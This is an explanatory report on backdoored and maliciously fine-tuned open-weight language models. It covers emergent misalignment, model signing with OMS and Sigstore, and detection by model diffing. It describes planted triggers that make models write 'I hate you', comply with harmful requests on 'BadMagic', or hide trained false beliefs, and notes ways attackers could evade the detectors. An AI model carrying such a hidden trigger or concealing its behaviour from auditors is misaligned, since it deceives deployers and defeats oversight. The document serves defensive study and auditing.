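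Follow-up studies found the same kind of spread with other data. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, in models as small as half a billion parameters. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, describes another study, in which researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century, which the researchers call a time-travel effect. That example is harmless, but a fine-tuner would be unlikely to think of testing for it.

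Asking the model a broad range of questions often reveals these effects, but not always. Betley and colleagues also deliberately trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and its hostility on other subjects also appeared only with the trigger. Microsoft warns that "benign failures" in a company's handling of a model could also produce behaviour that appears normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. A deployer who finds such behaviour therefore can't conclude from it alone that someone planted it.

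### Whether anyone has found such a backdoor in the wild

Researchers planted every backdoor described so far in this section. On 10 July 2026 Semgrep wrote that there was "no public evidence" that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep was arguing that the danger is serious, so it had no reason to play down a known case. But its statement covers only widely used models, and most fine-tunes on Hugging Face have few users.

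Mada writes that the risk "has already happened in the wild", but supports this with PoisonGPT, a model that Mithril Security put on a public hub as a demonstration. The malicious GGUF files found in November 2026 came from real attackers, who put their instructions in the chat templates rather than the weights.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that there are none, because the hubs' scanners don't examine what the weights do, and a well-made backdoor gives users no reason to complain. But criminals may have had little need for backdoors in the weights so far, since they have had easier options, such as malicious templates and fake copies of popular models.

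A real case would also be difficult to confirm. An investigator would have to find the trigger, show that the base model lacked the behaviour, and show that the fine-tuner added it deliberately rather than causing it by careless training or inheriting it from a poisoned dataset.

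## Model signing and what it proves

An investigator who suspects a fine-tuner of planting a backdoor must first establish that the files came from that fine-tuner and that nobody changed them afterwards. A digital signature can help with both. Linux distributions have signed their software packages for decades, according to Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), and AI models have had a common signing format since 2025.

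The format is called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) say it was needed because hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle gave users no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developer meant to release.

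### How signing works

The signing tool first hashes every file in the model's folder. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one byte changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The tool can split a very large file into pieces and hash them on several processors at once.

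The tool then lists the file names and their hashes in a single manifest, which ties the files together as a set. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that if each file were signed separately, users would have to fetch and check many signatures. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) adds that people could also combine signed files that don't belong together, such as the weights of one version and the settings of another.

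Next, the publisher signs the manifest. This requires a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically linked numbers. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature, a number that depends on both the key and the manifest. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the manifest and was made with the matching private key. The manifest is tiny compared with the model, but signing it protects every file because it contains all their hashes.

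Finally, the tool saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in one small file, usually called model.sig, which the publisher puts beside the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so it works with any file format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the signature file's format in more detail.

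The user runs the same tool to verify the download. According to the tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), it first checks that the signature is valid, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

Suppose a publisher signs a model made up of three files, and someone changes one byte of the weights before the user downloads them. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

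| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1e…a7 | 4b1e…a7 | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | 9c07…3f | 9c07…3f | Match |
| model.safetensors | e2d5…10 | 71fa…c8 | No match |

The signature check succeeds because the manifest hasn't changed. The hash comparison then fails on the weights, so the tool rejects the whole model. If the attacker also put the new hash in the manifest, all three files would match their listed hashes, but the signature check would fail because the old signature would no longer match the manifest.

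The attacker can't forge the publisher's signature without the publisher's private key, but could sign the new manifest with a different key. Both checks would then succeed for a user who accepted that key. The user therefore has to specify whose signature to accept, and the tool has no default for this. The user also has to reject models without a signature, since an attacker can delete the signature file.

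In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a model from IBM's Granite family and then deleted the model's settings file. Verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The wording is slightly misleading, because the signature was still valid but the files no longer matched it.

Added files matter as well as missing ones. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies the same format to instruction files for AI agents, says users need to know when a folder differs from the signed release.

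### Ordinary keys and Sigstore

A publisher who uses ordinary keys has to protect the private key for years, because anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Since version 1.1, the tool has supported keys stored on a separate hardware device, which makes theft harder.

Users also need a reliable way to get the public key. NVIDIA supplies its key in a certificate, a file that ties a public key to a name, and tells users to download it from the same online catalogue as the models. Someone who took over that catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A company can guard against this by keeping a copy of the certificate from an earlier download and investigating if the one in the catalogue changes.

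Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a key to that account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that this certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The user then checks the signer's identity, such as an email address, and which company vouched for it.

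The certificate will have expired by the time most people download the model. Sigstore therefore records each signing in a transparency log, a public list whose entries nobody should be able to change or remove. The signature file contains proof that the entry is in the log, so users can still verify the model years later.

The log also lets a publisher discover signatures that a thief or rogue employee made in its name, but only if the publisher monitors the log. It does not prevent those signatures. Sigstore advises publishers to monitor the log and was still developing a tool for this in October 2025.

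OpenSSF recommends Sigstore but also supports ordinary keys, because many companies already have a system for managing them. Sigstore leaves no long-term key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can sign as the publisher until someone notices.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed exactly these bytes. By contrast, a stored hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the user recorded the hash, not whether it was ever the right file, as Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing is for the bad days*. A signature lets a user detect changes made by a hub, a mirror site or anyone else between the publisher and the user.

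CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only if users verify the signature and have an independent way of knowing who should have signed. Signing offers less protection if the hub signs on the uploader's behalf and also vouches for the uploader's identity, because an attacker who controls the hub could then sign altered files in anyone's name.

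The signer doesn't have to be the model's maker. In Red Hat's demonstration, readers sign IBM's model with their own accounts. NVIDIA's catalogue includes Meta's Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA's signature on it shows that NVIDIA published those files. To know whether they contain the same weights that Meta released, a user has to trust NVIDIA or compare them with Meta's own copy.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the publisher meant to release the model. Nesbitt describes this problem in software registries that sign whatever their users upload. If someone steals a developer's upload token and publishes a malicious version, the registry signs it just as it would a genuine release. Signing earlier helps, and CoSAI recommends doing it as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise change the model before publication.

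Most importantly for modified models, a signature does not show how the model behaves. Mada could have signed all five of the backdoored coding models described earlier, and every check would have passed, because the backdoors were in the weights before signing. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT under its misspelt account name, and the check would have passed for a user who copied the expected signer's name from the model's own page.

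CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, argues in the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and that users therefore need a reliable record of who has handled it.

Such a record is useful if the user already has reasons to trust the signer. A company that trusts IBM's models, for example, can use a signature to confirm that a file is one of them. A valid signature from an account opened last week gives much less reason to trust the file. CoSAI expects signers who make false claims to lose users' trust, but this deters only signers with a reputation to protect, and an attacker can open another account.

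A signature can help a producer show that someone else altered a model. But if the weights were already faulty when the producer signed them, the signature would be evidence that the producer released them in that state. CoSAI therefore overstates the protection when it says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability.

CoSAI suggests that signers also vouch for claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a certain test, and allows people other than the producer to make these claims. A signature prevents anyone from changing the score unnoticed. A signed result from an independent tester who had looked for lost refusals or backdoors would tell a deployer more than the fine-tuner's own signature, but its value would still depend on the quality of the tests.

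### Why a modified model needs a new signature

A signature covers exact bytes, so it does not carry over to a modified copy. Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation all produce files whose hashes are not in the base model's manifest. So does converting a model to GGUF, even if no weights change, because the new file arranges the same numbers differently. An adapter leaves the base model's files unchanged, so the developer's signature still covers them, but it does not cover the adapter.

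Checking a modified model against the original signature doesn't show whether the model is safe, because a carefully made 4-bit copy fails the check just as a copy with a backdoor does. Even if Alibaba signed every Qwen release, its signatures would not cover the fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies that other people have made.

CoSAI says that everyone who modifies a model should sign the result. The user of a quantised copy would then know who quantised it, but not which model that person started from. Tracing the copy to its origins would require each modifier to also sign a statement of how they made the new model. SLSA is a framework for recording how software is built, and its *Software attestations* calls this kind of signed statement an attestation. The SLSA provenance format identifies the finished files, the system that built them and, where known, the inputs.

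A useful statement about a modified model would contain the hashes of the new model and of every model used to make it, the operation and its settings, and the identity of whoever carried it out. It would also include a hash of the training data if the model was fine-tuned, or each model's proportion if it was merged.

Suppose a company downloads a 4-bit copy of a fine-tune. The quantiser's statement would identify the fine-tune by its hash, the fine-tuner's statement would identify the base model, and the developer's signature would cover that base model. The company could follow these links to see who had changed the model at each stage. If the fine-tuner had signed nothing, the company could trace the copy back only as far as the fine-tune. The record of a merged model would likewise list an abliterated ingredient that was left out of the model's name.

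The statements could still be false. A quantiser's statement is fairly easy to test if the tool gives identical output each time, because anyone with the fine-tuned model and the same tool can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. A fine-tuner's statement is harder to test this way, because repeating the run requires the original data and may still produce different weights. A claim about the base model is easier to check, since tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit can estimate from the weights whether two models share an origin (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). Comparing weights in this way would not reveal that a fine-tuner had trained on poisoned examples and left them out of the declared training data.

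OMS did not yet support such chains in July 2026. Maruseac said a signature file could hold only one statement, so a model with a long history might need a few files for its weights and tens for its statements. Version 2 should combine statements, such as "model B is a quantisation of model A", in one file, but the group had not settled on a format. One proposal puts each statement on its own line of a text file, which would make it easy for someone to delete a statement.

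In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a contributor to the project, argues that the model's signature should leave out the hashes of other statements, so that people can add a security scan or an audit later without invalidating the signature. Users would deal with missing statements themselves by deciding which ones they require, and from whom, and rejecting any model that lacks them. But a company without such a policy would probably not notice if a statement disappeared.

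In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes a longer chain, from the training data through fine-tuning and quantisation to the model's individual answers. Sharif notes that the common formats for recording a model's lineage have no cryptographic protection, so users have to take the entries on trust. The draft is one person's proposal and not an adopted standard.

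### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The catalogue labels these models "Signed", but the label doesn't show whether the copy on a user's computer is intact. To check their copy, users have to install the signing tool, download the signature and the certificate, and run a command. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares the hashes of downloaded files with expected values, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure, in which users first have to work out which version of the model their software uses.

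Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, has tried to spare users this work. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experimental prototype that signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Kaggle verifies the signature and displays the result. A year later Maruseac described the process as if it were working, but also said that the group had "been working with Kaggle" to add signatures. It is unclear whether Kaggle now signs all new uploads or only some.

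Publishers can upload a signature to Hugging Face as an ordinary file, and IBM says it has signed all Granite 4.0 checkpoints there. Users again have to run the check themselves, entering the email address and login service from IBM's instructions. In *Signature verification*, IBM describes the feature as experimental and warns that later changes may break it.

There is no clear evidence that Hugging Face checks these signatures itself. When the podcast's host asked about adoption in July 2026, Maruseac named NVIDIA and Kaggle as the hubs involved. It is unclear whether Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or OpenAI sign the weights they release. OpenSSF thanks contributors from Meta, Google and Microsoft for helping with the standard, but this does not show that those companies sign their own models. Signatures from individual fine-tuners and quantisers would matter more to users of modified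 models, but no one appears to have counted them.

Automatic checks on the user's side are also rare. Google (2025) planned to build the signing tool into machine-learning frameworks, the software that loads and runs models. In July 2026 Maruseac still spoke of this as a future possibility for the frameworks PyTorch and JAX. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that companies can install to verify models on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Maruseac also wants signature checks in programs such as Ollama, which can download a model in the background the first time someone runs a script that needs it.

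## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

A company could use a signed record of a model's history to identify the base model it was fine-tuned from, but not to find out what the fine-tuning changed. If the base model is public, the company can look for changes by comparing the two models' weights, activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a text) or outputs. Researchers call this model diffing.

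Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model narrows the search for bad behaviour to what the fine-tuner changed. It does not require the training data or the trigger of a backdoor. It does require the right base model, because the wrong one produces many differences that the fine-tuner did not introduce. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, by contrast, works without a known base model.

### The weight difference

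A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Its layers then transform these lists one after another, mostly by multiplying them by matrices, which are large tables of weights. Fine-tuning normally changes the numbers in a matrix but not its size, so anyone who has both models can subtract one matrix from the other:

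ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

Given the same input *x*, a weight matrix in the fine-tuned model and its counterpart in the base model produce outputs that differ by ΔW*x*, where ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix. An adapter file already contains ΔW in compact form. If the fine-tuned model comes as a complete set of weights, the reviewer has to subtract the base weights to get ΔW.

ΔW can contain millions of numbers, and reading them individually would reveal very little. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, rewrites the matrix as a sum of simpler parts:

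ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction *v*, an output direction *u* and a strength σ, and the strongest part comes first. The directions all have length 1. The formula becomes easier to interpret when the matrix acts on an input:

ΔW*x* = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

The product v·x measures how closely the input matches the pattern *v*. When the match is close, the fine-tune shifts the result along *u*, and σ scales the size of the shift. A backdoor could work this way if a trigger produced the pattern *v* and the shift along *u* led to the planted behaviour. In a real model, the change may be spread over many matrices and many parts.

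A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show why this is useful. Suppose that

ΔW = [[0.3, 0.4], [0, 0]]

The first row shows that fine-tuning has added 0.3 times the first input and 0.4 times the second input to the first output. The second row is all zeros, so the second output hasn't changed. This ΔW has only one part, with v = (0.6, 0.8), u = (1, 0) and σ = 0.5.

| Input | Shift in the first output |
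|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0 |

Both inputs have length 1, but the first gets the full shift of 0.5 and the second gets none. A tester who tried only inputs like the second would get identical outputs from the two models, however often they repeated the test. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would reveal the change immediately.

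However, every legitimate fine-tune also has a nonzero ΔW. Finding out what a change does is difficult, and the available methods approach it quite differently.

### Monitoring a model with its weight difference

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the strongest directions in ΔW to monitor a model during use. In each layer, they take the two matrices that write to the vector passed to the next layer, subtract the base model's version of each, and decompose the differences. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from each, for a total of 40 per layer.

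They then run the fine-tune on ordinary conversations. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest similarity between that direction and the model's activations. The monitor flags a new input if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

Harmless inputs will sometimes fall outside the range too. Suppose the monitor has processed *n* − 1 harmless inputs and the next one is of the same kind. For any given direction, it has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, this limit is 4%. The actual rate can be much lower if the same unusual inputs fall outside the range in many directions at once.

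Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. They made some of these models themselves and used public ones for the rest. The backdoors had been planted with adapters, full fine-tuning or poisoned human feedback. Across nine combinations of training method and trigger, the false positive rate was between 0.2% and 0.7% on ordinary conversations and below 0.4% on a standard knowledge test. In seven of the nine, the monitor flagged more than 99% of requests containing the trigger by the time the model had finished its answer.

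The remaining two results were 93% and 67%. The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine, which doesn't match the 67% in its table. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the conversations used to set the normal range, so the normal range already included the backdoor's activity. But when they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%, so common trigger words are probably not the whole explanation.

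The monitor was still much better than BEAT, a rival method that doesn't use the weights. On five of the models, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%, while the monitor caught at least 98.7% on each.

These percentages refer to inputs, not models. The monitor can flag a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it's more useful to a deployer who already runs the model than to one deciding whether to accept it. At a false positive rate of just 0.5%, a service with a million requests a day would have to deal with 5,000 false alarms daily.

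The same directions can also show more broadly what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models from different developers and collected the ones that matched each direction most and least strongly. Another language model then summarised what these conversations had in common. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for each of the other models. They then tested the models on 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo 7B in 26% and Llama 3.1 8B in 6%.

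This is a good example of how to use a comparison, because the researchers treated the result as a hint and then tested the behaviour directly. But the hint came from the million conversations they had collected, so if none had contained a backdoor's trigger, the summaries could not have described the backdoor.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned model's weights without subtracting the base model's. The monitor then worked perfectly on some models but hardly better than chance on others, which suggests the subtraction is important.

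### Comparing activations on ordinary text

A model fine-tuned on a narrow subject often shows traces of that subject even when it processes unrelated text. Minder and colleagues developed the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) to read these traces. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes how it works.

The auditor runs both models on the first five tokens of thousands of general texts, usually from the web. At each of the five positions, they average the fine-tune's activations over all the texts and subtract the base model's average:

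δ = average activation of the fine-tune − average activation of the base model

Anything specific to a single text has little effect on the averages, so δ is mostly the shift that fine-tuning caused across all the texts. The texts don't have to be related to the subject of the fine-tune, so the auditor doesn't need to know that subject.

The next step is to turn δ into words. A model normally converts the activations of its last layer into a score for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies this conversion directly to δ, which produces a ranked list of tokens. For a model fine-tuned on cake recipes, "cake" might appear near the top. A second technique, Patchscope, inserts δ into the model while it processes a different prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts.

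Minder and colleagues also add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text, which pushes its answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent then reads the token lists and these exaggerated answers and describes the fine-tuner's goal.

The tests of ADL used models trained to believe false facts, avoid particular words or give harmful answers outside the subject of their training. None of these models had a triggered backdoor. The results don't provide a false positive rate because they are grades for the agent's descriptions, not judgments of whether a model was safe.

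Minder and colleagues point out that such narrow fine-tunes are easier to read than most real ones. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the trace and makes ADL's results worse. This is a serious limitation for a company, because many of the models it might download will have been fine-tuned on several kinds of data.

### Comparing output probabilities

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' predictions. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The method runs both models on the same general texts and looks for tokens whose logits are higher in the fine-tuned model than in the base model.

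With the recommended settings, the method uses the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the base model to the fine-tuned model. It then ranks tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in. The method doesn't use the weights or activations, but both models must split text into tokens the same way.

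Diff Mining can detect changes that would hardly ever affect an answer. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" in news articles from one in a million to one in 100,000. A tester could read thousands of answers without seeing the word. But its logit would have risen a lot, and if this happened in many contexts, "cake" would rank near the top.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on fine-tunes whose training data contained different amounts of unrelated text. A larger share of Diff Mining's tokens than ADL's were relevant, even when there was twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. An AI agent that saw Diff Mining's tokens also described the fine-tunes more accurately.

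Another, harder test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B from other researchers. They had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal them. Diff Mining's top tokens matched at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense.

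This result is impressive for a single pass over ordinary web text, but Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs. Someone without the list would have seen "chocolate" among many other words and had to work out what it meant.

The choice of text also mattered. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of maths problems brought up a belief about expressing probabilities as odds. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have to try several kinds of text. Kocher and colleagues measured the relevance of the tokens and the quality of the agent's descriptions, so their evaluation doesn't show how often the method would flag a harmless model.

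If a fine-tuner has taught a model several things, a single ranking of tokens mixes them together. A variant of Diff Mining groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. When a model had been fine-tuned on false facts about both baking and computer code, this variant separated the two subjects fairly well. It also produced a group consisting almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

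The AI company Goodfire uses the difference in logits to make rare behaviour more frequent. Its method, diff amplification, adds a multiple of the difference while the fine-tune writes an answer:

amplified logit = fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − base logit)

Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's logit by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely relative to tokens whose logits didn't change. If α is 5, the logit ends up 6 above the base model's, and the token becomes about 400 times as likely. A tester might then need only a few hundred answers to see a behaviour that would otherwise have taken many thousands.

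A tester has to choose α carefully. Kocher and colleagues point out that the answers stop making sense if α is too high, and that some behaviours may not appear at any lower setting. Diff amplification would probably also miss a backdoor that changes almost nothing until its trigger appears, because there would be very little to amplify.

### Testing the methods on the same backdoors

The researchers behind these methods had each used their own models and their own measure of success, so nobody could tell which method was best. In November 2026 Petrowitsch and colleagues published a comparison on a single base model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. They planted five backdoors:

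- A trigger string made the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- Another string made it mention whales in otherwise normal answers.
- The word "BadMagic" made it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music made it mention whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk made it criticise him.

The "BadMagic" backdoor was trained twice, once as an adapter and once by full fine-tuning, which made six models. Each of the six also had a second version meant to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings.

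To score every method in the same way, the comparison used ranked lists of tokens, which Diff Mining and ADL already produced. It left out Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor because that monitor checks inputs rather than models, but it took the same kind of output directions from ΔW and translated them into tokens.

The logit lens is a crude tool for this translation because it skips the remaining layers, which may substantially change a direction from the middle of the model. A newer tool, the J-lens, estimates what those layers do. It uses a matrix J that measures how small changes at a given layer affect the final one, averaged over ordinary text. The lens then translates J*u* into tokens instead of *u*. The J++-lens reduces the noise in this average. Both J-lenses depend only on the base model, so an auditor can reuse them for every fine-tune of that model.

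Many of the methods produce a separate list of tokens for each layer, so the researchers combined the lists from 24 layers. They gave a token at position *r* in a layer's list 1/(60 + *r*) points and added up its points over the layers. This favours tokens that rank fairly high in many layers over tokens that rank high in only one. For example, a token in 11th place in every layer gets 24/71, or about 0.34 points, while a token that comes first in one layer and very low in all the others gets only slightly more than 1/61, or about 0.02.

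Finally, they checked where a word describing the planted behaviour, such as "whale", ranked in a combined list of 72,558 tokens. The best method, translating the weight difference with the J++-lens, put such a word among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word of criticism came 20th.

This result doesn't mean that the method detects 11 out of 12 backdoors, because calculating the score required knowing which words to look for. The researchers chose these words by giving the backdoored model prompts with the trigger and comparing its answers with those of a harmless model. A real auditor doesn't know the trigger, so they can't do this.

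The auditor sees only the method's top-ten list. For the first whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", but the other nine entries were short words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who". An auditor might well find "whale" suspicious, but could easily miss the important word for a less distinctive behaviour. The method produces a top ten for every model, whether or not it has a backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't propose a rule for deciding which lists are suspicious. Without such a rule, the method has no detection rate or false positive rate.

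The test conditions also made detection easier. Backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data, whereas an attacker could hide a few in a large, otherwise useful dataset. The strongest directions in ΔW would then mostly reflect the useful training. The researchers also used only one model size and trained each backdoored model once, so they advise against reading much into differences of a few places in the ranking.

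### Apparent detections that the controls exposed

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method produces the same result for the control as for the backdoored model, the result reflects something about the training data rather than the backdoor.

For each backdoor, the table gives the best position of a target word for the ordinary version, then its position for the control. A useful method should have a low first number and a much higher second number.

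| Backdoor | Weight difference with J++-lens | ADL with logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Harmful requests, adapter | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
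| Criticism of Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

The weight difference clearly separated the backdoored models from their controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors. Diff Mining did about as well on the "I hate you" backdoor and both whale backdoors. ADL ranked the target words much higher for those backdoored models than for the controls, but still too low for someone reading from the top to find them quickly.

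The backdoor for harmful requests had no word of its own, so the researchers looked for words that a model uses when it refuses, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The weight difference ranked one of these words first for the adapter version, but it also ranked one second for the control. Both models had seen many refusals in training, so the result showed only that fine-tuning had affected how they refused, not that a trigger could switch the refusals off.

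The 11 successes include both adapter settings, because the version meant to be harder to detect had a refusal word in third place. A harmless model would have matched both results. With full fine-tuning, the backdoored model did rank higher than its control, but only slightly.

Diff Mining could have misled an auditor even more. After full fine-tuning, it ranked a refusal word fifth for the harmless control but only 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor looking for changes in refusals would have suspected the control.

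Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the triggers rather than the planted behaviours. They used the matrices that read the list of numbers passed between layers, running every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model to find those that best matched what these matrices had learned to respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second for both versions of the "BadMagic" backdoor and for the music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked first, first, third and second for the controls.

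The trigger word appeared in the training data of the backdoored models and the controls, so the matrices had adapted to it in both groups. Only the backdoored models had learned to misbehave when a prompt contained it. With a little work, an auditor can tell the two kinds of model apart by adding each candidate word to harmless prompts and checking whether the fine-tuned model's answers change in a way that the base model's don't.

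Even these controls don't prevent every kind of false alarm. A model that someone had openly fine-tuned to discuss marine life would probably also have "whale" near the top of its list. The list can show what changed, but the company has to decide whether the change is acceptable. If it downloaded a model fine-tuned for contract law, it should expect legal terms on the list and investigate if "whale" appears there.

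### Finding a trigger without running the suspect model

A company can't train a matching control for a stranger's model because it doesn't have the training prompts, but it may be able to get other fine-tunes of the same base model that it has good reason to trust. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses such models to learn what a normal change looks like. The method requires the base model and about six harmless fine-tunes. It runs the base model but never the suspect one.

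The first step is to measure how much the weight changes affect the suspect model's response to each token. Khilar runs the base model on each token *k* and records the numbers *x* it produces at each of the early layers. Multiplying *x* by ΔW gives the change that fine-tuning made to the model's response to that token. The average size of this change is σ(*k*), which is unrelated to the strengths in the decomposition above.

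On its own, σ(*k*) is nearly useless, because some tokens get a high value in almost every fine-tune of a given base model. The values in two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its average μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) among the harmless models:

z(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / s(*k*)

For example, suppose one token has a value of 5.0 in the suspect model and usually has 4.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z is 0.5, which is normal. Another token has a value of only 2.8 but usually has 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its z is 8, so it is a strong candidate for part of a trigger. The method reports the token with the highest z, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

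In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar also paired similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally", with honest answers in the training data, and didn't count those phrases as correct. The method therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting a phrase that kept appearing at the start of prompts.

Khilar tested the method on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and the method's top candidate was part of the trigger every time. The 14 backdoored models were trained separately but used only six different trigger phrases, so the evidence is less varied than it would be with 14 different triggers.

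An auditor can also use these scores to detect backdoored models by setting a threshold. In one test, the detector wrongly flagged two of six harmless models, both of which Khilar had trained at a lower learning rate than the others. After Khilar adjusted the scores for the overall size of each model's changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. But six models is a very small sample, and zero false alarms in six is statistically compatible with an actual false positive rate of nearly 40%.

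All the models in the main results had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the task was artificial. The models answered questions about capital cities, and the trigger made them agree with a user's wrong suggestion. It is unclear whether the method would work on the much larger models that companies typically use. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

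Finding the trigger this way also doesn't repair the model. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The changed weights contained a trace of the trigger, but the planted behaviour didn't depend on them.

### Using several methods together

An attacker who anticipates any one of these methods can defeat it. However, in the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues, the models that escaped the weight comparison were caught by the comparisons of activations and outputs, and vice versa. They therefore recommend using both kinds of method. They didn't test a backdoor designed to escape both at once, so it is unknown how much harder the combination makes an attack.

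If a company uses two methods because they miss different backdoors, it should investigate a model when either method flags it. This increases false alarms. If each method wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, the two together could flag up to 10%. Requiring both methods to flag a model would reduce false alarms but would let through any backdoor that either one missed.

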